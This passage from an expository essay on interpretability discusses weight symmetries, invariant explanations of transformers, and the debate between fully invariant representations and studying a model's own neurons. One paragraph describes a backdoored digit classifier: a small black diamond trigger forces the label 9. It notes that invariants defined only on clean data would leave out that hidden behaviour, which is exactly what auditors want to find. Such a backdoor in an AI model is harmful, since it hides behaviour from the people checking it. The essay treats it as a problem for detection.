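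They suggest that several explanations may be acceptable if each one predicts the model's behaviour and helps people control it. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions.

None of this refutes the argument for invariants, which rules out some explanations but doesn't imply that all the others are good. Invariance also makes further tests easier to interpret. Deleting a singular direction of a head's OV product has the same effect in every equivalent copy of the model, whereas the effect of deleting value coordinate 17 depends on which copy is used.

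### Where to cut the network and which inputs to allow

Which changes count as symmetries depends on what has to stay the same. A model normally uses a head's key vectors only to compute attention scores. But suppose a separate program saves memory by deleting the smallest coordinates of the stored keys. Changing U would then change which coordinates the program deletes, and possibly the text the system produces. The individual key coordinates therefore affect what the model and the program compute together.

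The class of allowed networks matters too. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) describes rescaling the residual stream by a different positive factor at every layer. The method scales the embedding and each block's output matrices, then multiplies each block's entire result, including the skip connection, by the ratio of the new factor to the old one. Because each block normalises its input, the network's function stays the same. However, an ordinary skip connection has no parameter for that ratio, so the rescaled network has a different architecture.

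In an ordinary transformer, the ratio of the stream's length at layer 20 to its length at layer 5 is therefore invariant for a given input, but in the wider class of networks it is arbitrary. The same is true of the size of J, the matrix of derivatives of the final stream with respect to an earlier layer's stream. Multiplying that layer's vector by J still gives an invariant reading, because the layer's factor cancels and the final normalisation removes the remaining factor. A trained readout that adds a bias would need refitting.

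Even the equivalence of two operations can depend on how their input is encoded. Rosario Freytes constructs two lossless encodings of the same information. With one, an operation that uses only the first token can distinguish the same inputs as attention can, but with the other, attention can access a variable that the one-token operation cannot.

The range of inputs matters for similar reasons. For example, LayerNorm's mean subtraction gives W_Q extra freedom that would disappear if a head could receive arbitrary vectors.

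Many more weight changes count as symmetries if the outputs only have to stay the same on a particular dataset. The earlier digit classifier labels any image with a small black diamond as a 9. If the dataset contains only clean images, any change to the trigger mechanism that preserves the outputs on those images is a symmetry. An explanation limited to the corresponding invariants would have to omit the trigger, which is what someone checking the model for hidden behaviour wants to find.

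Rosario Freytes argues that one way of dividing up a network is better than another only relative to a scientific question, but denies that this makes the result arbitrary. Once someone chooses the division and the standard of comparison, mathematics determines which computations are equivalent. A claim of invariance is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what must stay fixed and for which inputs.

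### Removing all degeneracy or keeping the neurons

Bushnaq and colleagues want a representation that does not change under any degeneracy, including those that a trained model has only on its own data. They argue that raw parameters and activations obscure a network's structure, and conjecture that a fully invariant representation would need only as many parameters as the effective parameter count. They also want to ignore noise, so they would count two transformers trained on modular addition as the same if both models behave identically once the parts that make them worse are deleted.

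As a practical step, they propose the Interaction Basis, which is invariant to the degeneracies caused by linearly dependent activations or gradients. They give some evidence that such a representation has fewer important connections between its elements, which would make it easier to interpret.

Cammarata takes nearly the opposite view, that a network's own neurons and circuits are already its legible building blocks. Tigges and colleagues also prefer to study a model directly, without training a second model to decompose it. Evidence on neurons gives this approach some support, although inneratom-ai and others dispute how clean the networks are.

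Gauge freedom hardly hinders the study of neurons, since it can only reorder and rescale them. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their activation is above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. Rescaling a gated unit doesn't change which activations fall in those two ranges, except that a negative factor swaps the ranges.

Comparisons between layers also don't depend on the choice of coordinates, because any rotation of the residual stream applies to all layers at once. For example, Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs keep roughly the same meaning across most of the model.

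The two approaches differ on how to treat ReLU neurons that always activate together on the training data, and can therefore be mixed without changing any output there. For Bushnaq and colleagues, only the space that two such neurons span would be meaningful. A researcher who works with neurons would keep them separate, because mixing them can change the output on other inputs. An input that activates only one of them would justify this separation, but only if the explanation is meant to cover such inputs. Both sides can accept the argument from invariance. They disagree about which inputs matter and, where several descriptions are valid, which one people find easier to use.

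### Which version of "only" survives

The results of fine-tuning or rounding a stored set of weights depend on the choice of coordinates, even though the exact function does not. The claim that only invariants can explain a model is therefore false if it covers every question about those weights. It is also too strict if "invariant" means "determined by the function", since that would exclude most statements about how a model reaches its answers.

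The claim that only invariant quantities can explain a model still holds in a conditional form. An explanation must first specify which outputs, internal quantities and interventions it has to predict, and on which inputs. It may then contain only claims that stay true under every change of the weights that preserves all of these. For the usual question of how a transformer processes text, this rules out explanations that rely on the stored coordinates of queries, keys, values or the residual stream. Explanations can still use attention patterns, head contributions and single neurons, but only experiments on the model can show which of them explain its behaviour.
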